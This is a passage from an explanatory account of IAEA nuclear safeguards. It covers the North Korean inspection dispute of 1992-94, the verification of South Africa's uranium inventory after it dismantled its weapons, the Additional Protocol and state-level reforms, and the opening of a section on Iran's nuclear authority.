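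Old plutonium could not explain the 1991 date either. By 1992, material purified in 1975 would have contained more americium-241 than plutonium-241, so mixing some of it into a sample from 1990 would make the sample look older, not younger.

North Korea had a better answer on irradiation. It said the arrangement of the control rods had reduced the flow of neutrons on one side of the reactor, and the agency had failed to allow for the resulting differences between fuel rods. That is physically plausible, and some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how the reactor had run could explain a few of the inconsistencies. But North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account, whereas South Africa, whose inventory the agency was checking in the same period, opened its records.

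### Grams or kilograms

The samples showed that the declared history was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing. A swipe can reveal the age and composition of a trace, but the trace may look the same whether 50 grams or 5 kg passed through the glove box. In January 1993 IAEA officials told North Korea that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

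Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have processed more fuel from the small research reactor than it admitted, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of plutonium. Or it might have unloaded a large part of the 25-megawatt reactor and extracted several kilograms.

Albright estimated the upper end of the range from a shutdown of the reactor in 1989. The American defence secretary said publicly that it had lasted 100 days, but another official later put it closer to 70. In that time, North Korea could have removed between half and all of the fuel, or 25 to 50 tonnes. Judging by the isotopes in the samples, each tonne contained about 0.285 kg of plutonium:

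25 tonnes × 0.285 kg per tonne ≈ 7 kg

50 tonnes × 0.285 kg per tonne ≈ 14 kg

If the plant recovered 90 per cent, North Korea would have had 6 to 13 kg of separated plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The calculation shows only what was possible. Nobody outside North Korea knew whether it had one or two unloading machines in 1989, and Albright warned that published estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to be caught underestimating the stock. North Korea maintained that nearly all the original fuel was still in the reactor.

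Two kinds of physical evidence could have narrowed the range. Separating plutonium from tonnes of fuel leaves far more radioactive waste than processing 70 rods, so the amount of waste would have indicated how much fuel the plant had processed. The fuel in the reactor would have shown whether it had been there since 1986. North Korea prevented the agency from examining either properly.

### The hidden waste sites

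In the autumn of 1992, governments began giving the IAEA information about two apparent waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared. The most important evidence was a series of American satellite photographs taken over many years. Such satellites are an example of national technical means, the remote sensors a state uses to check another state.

One site was an outdoor store. Early photographs showed a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes, typical of waste stores beside Soviet-supplied research reactors. Iraq had a similar structure next to such a reactor. In later photographs, earth and landscaping covered the North Korean structure. The declared waste store nearby was new and barely used.

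The other site was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early photographs showed that it had two storeys, and that trenches which might have held pipes ran to it from the laboratory. Later ones showed a single storey, because someone had piled earth around the lower floor. Inspectors had visited on 14 September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen only a one-storey building under military control. They had no equipment for finding a hidden basement.

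An American official told Albright that North Korea had camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began. It had evidently prepared for visual inspection but not for what laboratory analysis of swipe samples could reveal.

### The dispute over intelligence

The IAEA asked several times to visit the two sites and take samples. North Korea refused, although it had earlier invited IAEA officials to go anywhere in the country. It said the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and it objected to the agency's use of information from a third party.

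On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested access to both sites and to more records under the special inspection clause of the safeguards agreement, the first such demand on an unwilling state. IAEA staff showed the Board of Governors the satellite photographs, a kind of presentation it had never before received about one country. On 25 February the Board backed the request without a vote, called access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report within a month.

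North Korea had some grounds for objecting to the intelligence. The photographs came from the United States, with which it considered itself at war. A government that supplies intelligence can select what to show and might even invent it. An agency that inspected any site one member named could also be used to spy on military bases. In its withdrawal statement in March, North Korea said that the Americans had fabricated the information and that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts" of the United States.

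The order of events weakens this argument. The inconsistencies had emerged in July 1992, before the intelligence arrived, from samples that North Korea had allowed the inspectors to take. The photographs suggested where the agency might find an explanation. Inspectors did not have to take the American interpretation on trust, because they could test it by going into the building and looking for a basement. Blix also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples.

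North Korea gave notice on 12 March that it would withdraw from the NPT. It blamed a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and the demand for a special inspection. Withdrawal required three months' notice, so North Korea's safeguards obligations continued in the meantime. It suspended the withdrawal in June, days before it was due to take effect.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance for refusing access to the sites and records, and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Neither finding required the Board to establish how much plutonium was missing, so North Korea could not avoid them by withholding the evidence needed to calculate the amount. But the Board could not force North Korea to grant access, and in May the Security Council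 only called on it to comply.

### The unloading of the reactor

Inspectors could still reconstruct the reactor's history from its fuel. If the fuel was the original load, as North Korea said, it had been in the reactor for eight years. Fuel loaded during the 1989 shutdown would have been there for about five and would have absorbed fewer neutrons than the original fuel in the same position.

A rod's position mattered because fuel at the centre of a reactor absorbs several times as many neutrons as fuel near the edge. A lightly irradiated rod could therefore be an original from the edge or a replacement from closer to the centre. To tell them apart, the IAEA wanted to watch the unloading and select a few hundred of the roughly 7,700 rods from known positions in the core.

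On 12 May 1994, North Korea told the agency that unloading had already begun. It agreed to let inspectors watch the rest but would not let them select rods. It later offered them samples from the storage pond. The inspectors declined because they could not have known where in the reactor each rod had been.

North Korea had earlier said removing the fuel would take two months. It brought in a faster machine that Western intelligence had not known about, worked around the clock and had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June the agency declared it could no longer select the rods it needed, because although the fuel still existed, the record of where each rod had sat was gone. North Korea may have had ordinary reasons to refuel, but these do not explain why it refused to let inspectors choose rods as they came out.

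On 10 June the Board concluded that North Korea was widening its non-compliance, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA. Albright estimated that the unloaded fuel contained 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg. North Korea would have had to separate the plutonium before using it in weapons.

An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the main plants in return for two new reactors of a less dangerous type. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from November 1994 until December 2002 to monitor the freeze. They could confirm that the frozen plants were idle, but outside Yongbyon they had authority to inspect only one unfinished reactor. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, which the inspectors would have had no way to find.

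The agency estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 report. North Korea would not discuss a plan for doing so, and 17 rounds of technical talks left the main questions unresolved. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another limited freeze, but North Korea ended all cooperation in April 2009.

### What the IAEA can see now

Since then the agency has relied on satellite images and open sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). These sources can reveal a good deal about activity at known sites. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) describes how the agency inferred from steam and occasional deliveries of chemicals that the Radiochemical Laboratory was separating plutonium again in 2025. The agency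 detected the steam from late January, and signs of work continued until September.

The IAEA identified a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon partly by its shape. North Korea began building it in December 2024, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said the building resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Stronger evidence came a year later, when North Korea's leader visited an enrichment plant and state media published photographs. The IAEA found the layout in the photographs consistent with the Yongbyon building, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).

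In its next annual report, the IAEA said the building could hold up to 28 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges. It also reported that an expanded annex at Kangson had started operating (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). By late October 2026, North Korea had finished the outside of an extension to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

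Outsiders can observe buildings, steam and deliveries at North Korea's nuclear plants, but these do not show how much nuclear material it holds. The Open Nuclear Network (2026) lists current stocks among the things outsiders know poorly about the plants. VERTIC, a London group that studies verification, estimates that the enrichment plants at Yongbyon and Kangson could together make about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, or roughly 14 of the IAEA's significant quantities. This is an estimate of capacity, and actual output depends on how well the centrifuges run and what North Korea uses them to make. In April 2026 Grossi cited an estimate of "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). Inspectors would have to weigh and sample the material to check such figures, but they have not been able to enter the country for 17 years.

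## South Africa's 1991 inventory: checking a former weapons state that cooperated

While North Korea was refusing inspectors access to its waste sites, South Africa was showing them 15 years of records from its enrichment plants. It had secretly built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then joined the NPT. The inspectors had to find out whether it had kept back any of the uranium.

### An inventory that did not mention the weapons

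South Africa began making highly enriched uranium in January 1978 at a pilot plant outside international safeguards, beside the Pelindaba nuclear centre near Pretoria. It used the uranium in gun-type weapons, a simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had six complete devices and the uranium core of a seventh by November 1989, when the government decided to stop. Staff melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state company that had produced it. The last of it arrived on 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT in July, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 16 September.

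The initial report followed on 30 October. It listed the highly enriched uranium but did not disclose that much of it had come from weapons. Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC, argued that the NPT applies only from the date a state joins, so South Africa had no duty to reveal weapons it no longer had. *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, an account of the investigation by three officials from the IAEA's safeguards department (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), also says that South Africa did not have to state what the material had been for. An initial report can therefore be complete and still conceal a weapons programme that has ended.

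South Africa's weapons program was not well hidden. In July 1991, before South Africa had filed anything, a CIA brief (1991) described the pilot plant as a producer of weapons-grade uranium. Perricos, who led the inspection team, recalls in the PNNL conversations that the declared stock was too large to be only fuel for South Africa's research reactor. In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

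### Access without frank answers

The team's first findings appeared a year later, in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). South Africa had let the inspectors into every place they asked to see. One was Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert that they visited because of information from member states. There they found a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor, which their hosts said the air force used as a store and workshop. The inspectors took environmental samples and reported no evidence of nuclear explosive tests at the site.

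That was correct, because South Africa had never exploded a device there. But it had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground tests, and Stumpf later wrote that it built a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987. The inspectors had very probably stood in that shed.

They also visited Building 5000 at Pelindaba, which the AEC described as an abandoned facility for reactor experiments. Cochran (1994) writes in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* that it was probably the site of early weapons manufacture. Baeckmann and colleagues recall that officials readily opened these places but professed not to know exactly what had happened in them. The inspectors had reached the right buildings but still did not know what they had been used for.

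President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered staff to destroy the programme's documents, and they had finished doing so the day before he spoke.

### The gap in the uranium balance

An enrichment plant does not create uranium-235. It takes in natural uranium and divides it into an enriched product and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium, known as tails. Inspectors can therefore test a declared stock with a balance:

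uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses

If the tails contain less uranium-235 than the operator says, more must have gone into the product, and the operator may have hidden some of that product.

In 1992 the team found "apparent discrepancies" in the balances of the pilot plant and of a larger plant that made fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station. The IAEA's reports to the General Conference do not give the size of these discrepancies. Baeckmann and colleagues say only that the direction of the discrepancies could be read as a difference in the stock of uranium-235.

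Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated the gap at the pilot plant from the AEC's public statements. The AEC had said that the uncertainty in the balance was 526 kg of uranium-235, more than five times the gap. The gap was therefore less than 105 kg, and Cochran thought it was probably more than 88 kg, because the AEC had not said "more than six times". He concluded that South Africa had declared less highly enriched uranium than the balance implied.

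| Pilot plant, from Cochran's figures | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| In the tails | about 1,690 kg |
| In highly enriched uranium, as implied by the balance | about 758 kg |
| In highly enriched uranium, as presumably declared | about 662 kg |
| Apparent shortfall | 88 to 105 kg |
| Uncertainty in the balance | ± 526 kg |

The shortfall is about four IAEA significant quantities. Cochran estimated that it was enough for two weapons, because gun-type bombs use a lot of uranium.

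Nearly all the uncertainty came from the tails. South Africa had about 370,600 kg of them, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 per cent. The standard error of that average was 0.071 percentage points:

370,600 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

Doubling this, to give a range that should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time, produces the 526 kg.

The tails were hard to measure because plant managers had regarded depleted uranium as nearly worthless and had no formal programme for measuring it. They had also filled the storage cylinders in layers, and the uranium-235 content had varied from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent over the plant's life. The AEC calculated MUF every year for its financial audits, but managers had been unwilling to interrupt production for a proper stocktaking, and the inspectors set the figures aside as too uncertain.

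A shortfall of about 100 kg was well within the 526 kg margin of error, so it was not evidence of cheating. But a margin that large could also have concealed about 20 significant quantities. Cochran pointed out that more accurate measurements of the tails might increase the discrepancy as easily as reduce it.

### Rebuilding the plant's output

So the team also worked out how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made. It used thousands of operating records, which showed how many separating units were available each day, how much uranium went in and what came out. One inspector recalls in the PNNL conversations that the team recreated 15 years of operation with hand calculators.

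Inspectors had to check shutdowns as carefully as production, since a state could hide output by claiming that its plant had been idle. The AEC said that a runaway reaction between the process gases had stopped the plant in August 1979, and that it had withdrawn no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. The inspectors compared these statements with registers of feed and product and with the plant's electricity consumption. The electricity figures went back only to 1980, so the inspectors could not use them to check the first period of production, in 1978 and 1979. Technical reports written while the plant was operating also described chemical losses that had reduced its output.

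Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but by luck many of South Africa's had survived from the mid-1970s. To check that they were genuine, the team took samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink. The results agreed with one another and with the dates on the pages. The inspector who worked most closely with the logs had never doubted them, because he had come to recognise the habits of individual operators.

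Dating a page can show when it was written but can't confirm that its contents are true. However, the operators wrote the early logs when South Africa had no serious plan to join the NPT, so they had little reason to falsify them for inspectors. Anyone forging the logs later would have had to invent thousands of consistent entries on paper of the right age.

By September 1993 the team had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. Much of the reduction came from re-examining records of the uranium that staff had recovered after the plant closed. The IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium fed into it, and that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The IAEA did not say how large a discrepancy remained, and Cochran's estimate rests on earlier figures that the AEC gave in July 1993.

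The larger plant took longer to check. Baeckmann and colleagues describe how inspectors modelled its operation day by day and found a period when the operating logs did not match the accounts. The logs showed far more uranium-235 going into the tails store than the accounts did, and samples from the store supported the logs. The accountants had entered inaccurate nominal values instead of measurements, and correcting those values removed most of the discrepancy.

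In this case the national accounts were wrong and the operators' working records were right. The inspectors and South Africa's accounting authority found other mistakes in the initial report, and South Africa corrected them. An error in a first inventory is therefore weak evidence of deceit. North Korea's errors were more suspicious because it would not let inspectors examine the evidence that might have explained them.

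### The weapons records and the waste

After de Klerk's announcement, the team added nuclear weapons experts and began to check the weapons programme. It audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the AEC and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the devices. The dismantling records were detailed enough to match against the AEC's accounts, and the IAEA concluded that all the uranium supplied for weapons had been returned. Inspectors also compared the serial numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks for each weapon, and interviewed the people who had run the programme.

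South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme, on the grounds that it was ordinary metal. It also had not recorded how staff dismantled the non-nuclear parts of its first device. The agency could say only that it had no indication that "substantial amounts" of natural or depleted uranium were missing.

Waste was another weak point, because filters and scrap from the plants contained uranium that had to be counted in the material balance. The PNNL conversations describe thousands of drums stacked on a hill where cobras and pythons lived. The inspectors wanted a random sample, but that could have meant reaching the last drum in the last row, so they settled for a rough estimate. Kelley, the team's weapons engineer, writes that work to determine the contents of some of the highly enriched waste lasted until 2012.

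### What the inspectors still had to take on trust

South Africa gave the agency a standing invitation to visit any place at any time, "within reason", as Stumpf put it. The team used this invitation to visit sites on South Africa's list and others the team had identified itself, and found no sign of an undeclared facility.

In one important exception to its openness, the government would not identify its foreign suppliers, because disclosure could have exposed people and companies to prosecution for breaking sanctions. It therefore withheld the shipping documents for imported uranium, some of which had fed the pilot plant until 1979, so the inspectors could not check that part of the feed against the sellers' records. They did analyse samples and found no evidence that South Africa had fed imported low-enriched uranium into its plants, a step that would have let it make more bomb material.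 Kelley thought the restrictions were reasonable and did not think they prevented a resolution.

*Rightwing goes nuclear* (Taljaard, 1995) reported allegations that South Africa had made 16 devices and that the IAEA had missed up to ten of them. On Cochran's assumption of up to 60 kg of highly enriched uranium per weapon, ten more would have contained about 540 kg of uranium-235. The balance already appeared to be about 100 kg short, so the tails figure would have had to be wrong by a further 440 kg. That is within the 526 kg margin, so the balance alone could not have ruled out the allegation. The operating records made it much less plausible, because the plant would have had to produce about 80 per cent more than South Africa declared without any sign of this in its logs.

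Outsiders cannot easily repeat the check. The IAEA did not publish the quantities, and South Africa still keeps the enrichment level of its remaining stock secret, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). Kelley adds that the agency lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa in the late 1990s, and that some of them were found in 2008 and then shredded. The agency formally concluded only in 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

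The government had also decided to disarm before the inventory check began. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the Koeberg power station and two facilities at Pelindaba under older agreements that covered only those sites. Armscor was assembling weapons about 15 km from Pelindaba, and the inspectors had no right to inspect that site. They gained access to the enrichment records only after South Africa had closed the pilot plant, dismantled the weapons and decided it wanted other countries to believe it. Even then, the main investigation took 21 months, and Stumpf complained that outside pressure during that time might, in other circumstances, have derailed the process.

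## The powers inspectors gained after Iraq and North Korea

South Africa satisfied the inspectors by giving them much more than its safeguards agreement required. The IAEA could not expect every government to do the same, so during the 1990s it tried to obtain the right to some of the information and access that South Africa had volunteered.

Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, attribute the failure in Iraq mainly to the safeguards system rather than to how the IAEA ran it. The agency first made changes allowed under existing safeguards agreements, then asked states to accept new obligations in the Additional Protocol.

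### Special inspections and earlier notice

In 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency could request special inspections at places a state had not declared. The decision removed any doubt about a right the agency had hardly used, without changing the text of INFCIRC/153. The agency still had no means of getting in if a state refused, as North Korea did the following year.

The Board also moved up the deadline for reporting a new nuclear plant. Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, the technical annex to each safeguards agreement, sets this deadline. Under the old version, a state had to submit design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could spend years building an enrichment plant in secret without breaking the rule. Under modified Code 3.1, it must report the plant as soon as it decides to build. Rosenthal and colleagues consider this the most important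 of the early changes.

The new deadline makes an unfinished plant much stronger evidence of cheating. Iraq could have argued under the old rule that its report on the plant at Ash Sharqat, which had no separators when the 1991 war began, was not yet due. Under modified Code 3.1, failing to report a plant under construction is already a breach, and the agency does not have to show that uranium was ever there.

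Early notice also lets inspectors compare a plant with its drawings while the walls are still open. They are doing this at a fuel factory in Japan whose main building is due for completion in March 2028. A state that intends to hide a plant will ignore the deadline for giving notice, so someone still has to find the plant by other means.

### Programme 93+2

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a wider review called Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and its planned length of two years. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) describes how staff separated the measures that existing agreements allowed from those that might need new legal authority. In June 1995 the Board took note of a plan to start on the measures that were already allowed, which included environmental sampling and satellite images.

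After environmental sampling proved useful in Iraq and North Korea, the agency made it a general tool. It uses samples of nuclear material to check the figures in a state's accounts, and environmental samples to look for work that the accounts leave out. Suppose a government declares that a plant enriches uranium only to 4 per cent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. Even if every cylinder in the store matched the accounts, the government would still need to explain a particle of 60 per cent uranium on a wall. But as in North Korea, the particle would not show how much material the plant had made.

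The analysis does not depend on the accused state or on any single rival. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency's own laboratories near Vienna work with a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories, some in China, Russia and the United States. The agency regularly compares the laboratories' results to check their accuracy.

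Unannounced inspections addressed the risk that a state would plan its cheating around expected visits, as Iraq had intended to do at the Osirak reactor. The agency now made more use of its existing right to carry out some routine inspections without warning. However, the model agreement, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires the agency to consider the operator's work schedule and, where practicable, to tell the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect. The right also covers only routine inspections, which take place at declared facilities.

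The agency also became less reluctant to use information from outside the inspected state. It now collects news, scientific publications, trade data, commercial satellite images and information from third parties, including governments, and compares them with the state's declarations. Its analysts can order pictures directly from satellite companies' catalogues. Some of the satellites carry radar, which works at night and through cloud, and some pass over the same place often enough to show construction as it happens.

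### The Additional Protocol

The remaining measures required states to accept new obligations. A committee negotiated the Model Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it that May. Each state that adopts the protocol must send the agency a much broader description of its nuclear activities, most of it within 180 days, and update the description every year.

| What the older accounts left out | What a state declares under the protocol |
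|---|---|
| Uranium not yet pure enough for full accounting | The capacity and output of mines and ore mills, and stocks above 10 tonnes at any one location |
| Material exempted from safeguards | Its quantity, use and location |
| Other buildings around a declared plant | A map of the site, with a description of every building |
| Research that uses no nuclear material | The location and nature of fuel-cycle work that the government funds, authorises or controls |
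| Workshops that make nuclear equipment | The scale of production of listed items |
| Trade in nuclear equipment | Exports of listed items, every three months |
| Future plans | Approved plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years |

Several of these entries match what Iraq had done. It had extracted yellowcake from its own phosphate, made plutonium from exempted fuel and developed separators in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors never entered. A dishonest government can leave such things out of the new declarations too. But the protocol would have required Iraq to describe each of those buildings, which the old rules did not, and inspectors can test a description. For example, a swipe from the floor of a declared warehouse may show that the building has another use.

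Reports of equipment exports can provide a check from outside the importing country. The exporting state reports the sale, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm it. Rosenthal and colleagues show how far the negotiators cut this measure back. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports and that it verify the reports, but the final text requires regular reports only of exports and provides for no systematic verification. The lists also omit dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. If a government bought general-purpose machine tools and made its own centrifuge parts, the purchases would not appear in the trade reports, although it would have to declare the workshop if the parts were on the manufacturing list.

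### Where inspectors may go, and how soon

The protocol also created a new kind of visit, called complementary access. Inspectors may ask to see any building on a declared nuclear site without having a particular suspicion, and the same rule covers mines and places where the state has declared exempted material. At research centres and equipment factories away from nuclear sites, they need a question or inconsistency to resolve.

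Inspectors may also request access to any other location in the country if they have a question to resolve. They take environmental samples there first, and may make visual checks and radiation measurements only if the samples do not settle the question. This resembles a special inspection but is easier to request, because the agency does not first have to declare the state's information inadequate.

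The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice for most visits, including those to places the state has never declared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Inspectors already visiting a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency must give its reasons in writing. It must also let the state explain any inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

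Iraq's removals in 1991 showed that a state can easily load trucks in 24 hours, but removing every trace of uranium from a building in that time is much harder. At Tuwaitha, the power to inspect declared sites at shorter notice would have been more useful.

A state can still negotiate what inspectors see by asking for "managed access", under which the two sides agree on restrictions that protect commercial secrets, safety or information useful to bomb-makers. The restrictions must not prevent inspectors from giving credible assurance that no nuclear work is hidden there. If a state is "unable" to open an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring place or by other means. Governments may need this flexibility to protect military bases, but a state that is cheating can also use it to delay inspectors.

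The protocol also forbids the agency from checking the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors choose a few places to visit and leave many of a state's statements untested in any given year. Governments accepted much wider access partly because the agency would use it selectively.

### Judging a country as a whole

Before these reforms, the agency planned its inspections plant by plant. Its criteria set out how often inspectors should visit each type of facility and what they should measure. The agency assumed that any state might have everything else it needed to make a bomb, so two countries with identical reactors would receive much the same inspections, even if only one had the skills to build a reprocessing plant.

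Under the state-level approach, staff combine all the information they have about a country and use it to decide what to look for. They begin with acquisition path analysis, which lists every technically plausible way the country could obtain material for a weapon. If its only nuclear facility is a reactor, for example, it could remove used fuel and extract the plutonium in a hidden plant. Inspectors check for the first step by counting fuel at the reactor. To check for the second, the agency might take swipe samples at research institutes and study the country's scientific work for signs of interest in extracting plutonium.

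Staff also estimate how long each path would take, using a model of a hidden plant with standard times for processing one significant quantity of material. A path of two years or less counts as near term, and one of five years or more as long term. Staff give the most attention to short paths and those that involve weapons-usable material. By mid-2025 the agency had used this revised method for 45 countries. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

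The agency considers six factors in deciding how to inspect a country, and one is the technical quality of its SSAC. Cooley and Moran explain in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that even an excellent system can reduce the agency's work only to a limited extent, because the agency must assume that a national authority would be complicit in any diversion by its government. The authority's inspectors may keep more detailed records than the agency does, but when Cooley and Moran wrote, the agency had not worked out how to rely on those records without making its own checks less effective. The agency can share the national authority's instruments if it can authenticate and calibrate them itself.

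### The objection from some states

Some member states objected that this approach was subjective and could be driven by intelligence. Under the old criteria, every state could see why it received the number of visits it did. When officials in Vienna assess a country as a whole, their opinion of its government may influence the result. Information from third parties raises the same worry North Korea had voiced about intelligence from a hostile government, and the accused state may be unable to examine the source. In 2012 the General Conference asked the Director General to explain the approach.

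The IAEA replied in 2013 that it assessed the six factors objectively, excluded political considerations and did not rate states. Path analysis dealt with what a state could technically do, not what it intended, and the agency based its conclusions on its own findings. It later standardised the method with help from experts in 13 countries, including Brazil, Russia and the United States. In 2025 the IAEA said this let it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

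The reply is convincing on path analysis, because two analysts with the same model plant and the same list of a country's facilities should reach similar estimates, and a state can challenge the technical assumptions. The reply is weaker on cooperation, another of the six factors. Cooley and Moran, who support the approach, considered scoring the factors numerically but decided that most of what the factors cover "cannot be meaningfully quantified". Somebody has to judge whether a late answer reflects an overworked office or an attempt to hide something.

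Standard methods do not solve the problem with intelligence either. The agency can treat a tip as no more than a reason to look, as it did with North Korea's waste sites, but it then needs the state to let inspectors in.

### Two different assurances

The agency now reports two main levels of assurance for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. For those without the Additional Protocol in force, it can conclude only that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The "broader conclusion" is that *all* nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use. The agency can draw it only if the protocol is in force and a completed evaluation of the country has found no indication of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. Even a wide search can miss something, so the broader conclusion does not prove that the state has nothing undeclared.

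By 30 June 2025, 144 states had the protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. The 144 were made up of 138 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and India. Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which brings the total to at least 146.

Far fewer states have received the broader conclusion. The IAEA reached it for 75 states for 2025, the same number as for 2024, while 63 others had the protocol in force but were still being evaluated. A state may still be under evaluation for reasons unrelated to a secret programme. Cooley and Moran attribute a number of these cases to poor cooperation, which can mean that the national authority lacks staff, money or legal powers. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from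 checking some of its declared material, although they found no sign of a proliferation concern.

The lowest group is 13 states for which the agency draws no conclusion. They have little or no nuclear material and still use an old form of an agreement called a small quantities protocol. The old form suspends their duty to file an initial report and the agency's right to inspect, so the agency has no account to verify.

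Once a state has the broader conclusion, inspectors can also generally make fewer visits to check its declared material. They may, for example, accept a longer delay in detecting the removal of used reactor fuel, because they are more confident that the state has no hidden plant to process it. If they are wrong, the agency has relaxed its checks on the fuel that the hidden plant would need.

### What states can still refuse

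No state has to accept the Additional Protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues found that by March 2009 only six non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT with more than one nuclear facility had not adopted it: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Some of them had substantial nuclear industries. A government may also apply the protocol provisionally before it enters into force, which gives inspectors access without a permanent commitment. Iran has stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1, and the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board that September called on it to implement them.

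Even where the protocol is in force, inspectors need to know where to look. They can visit the buildings on a declared site one by one, but they cannot search a whole country that way. Satellite images help only if analysts recognise what they show, which they failed to do at Tarmiya. The protocol also allows for wide-area environmental sampling, which could narrow the search. Inspectors would collect samples across a region to look for traces from an unknown plant. The agency may not ask for this until the Board has approved the technique and the procedures for it. Inspectors therefore often still depend on a government with its own intelligence service to tell them where a hidden plant is.

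## Iran's undeclared enrichment sites and the reports of its own nuclear authority

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA entered into force in May 1974. For more than two decades, Iran has tested the agency's newer powers, applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 in some years and refusing both in others. It built a large enrichment programme that inspectors visited constantly, but also used uranium and enrichment sites that it did not report.

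### Who files Iran's reports

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) is a government body founded in 1974. According to the IAEA's country profile *Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), it is responsible for all development of nuclear technology, and it builds and runs power stations through subsidiary companies. It also deals with the IAEA through its own safeguards office. In October 2003, the AEOI's president and one of its vice-presidents sent the letters in which Iran admitted a series of secret experiments.

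Iran has a separate nuclear regulator on paper, the Iran Nuclear Regulatory Authority, whose main task is safety. But an organisation chart from the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) also lists the regulator's head as an AEOI vice-president. Foreign experts who reviewed the regulator in 2010 praised its staff and urged the government to pass a law making it independent, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission to the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2010). In an interview for Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran's nuclear development*, the regulator's head included himself when describing the country's expansion plans: "We are aiming for 20,000 MWe by 2040."

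The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) files the accounts for plants that it owns. A country with few nuclear specialists may have nowhere else to put the job, so this is not in itself a sign of cheating. But it means Iran lacks the separation between plant operators and accounting officials that, under INFCIRC/153, counts in a state's favour. If an AEOI laboratory reports that it has lost some uranium, the office that sends the figure to the IAEA belongs to the same organisation.

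An independent regulator would have helped only a limited amount, because officials above the AEOI made the main decisions about disclosure. In October 2003, Hassan Rouhani, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, told the IAEA that Iran would reveal its past work. After the attacks of June 2025, inspectors needed the same council's permission to visit any site, according to Tabnak's *No IAEA inspectors in Iran, says Iranian AEOI spokesman*.

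### Natanz and the Kalaye workshop

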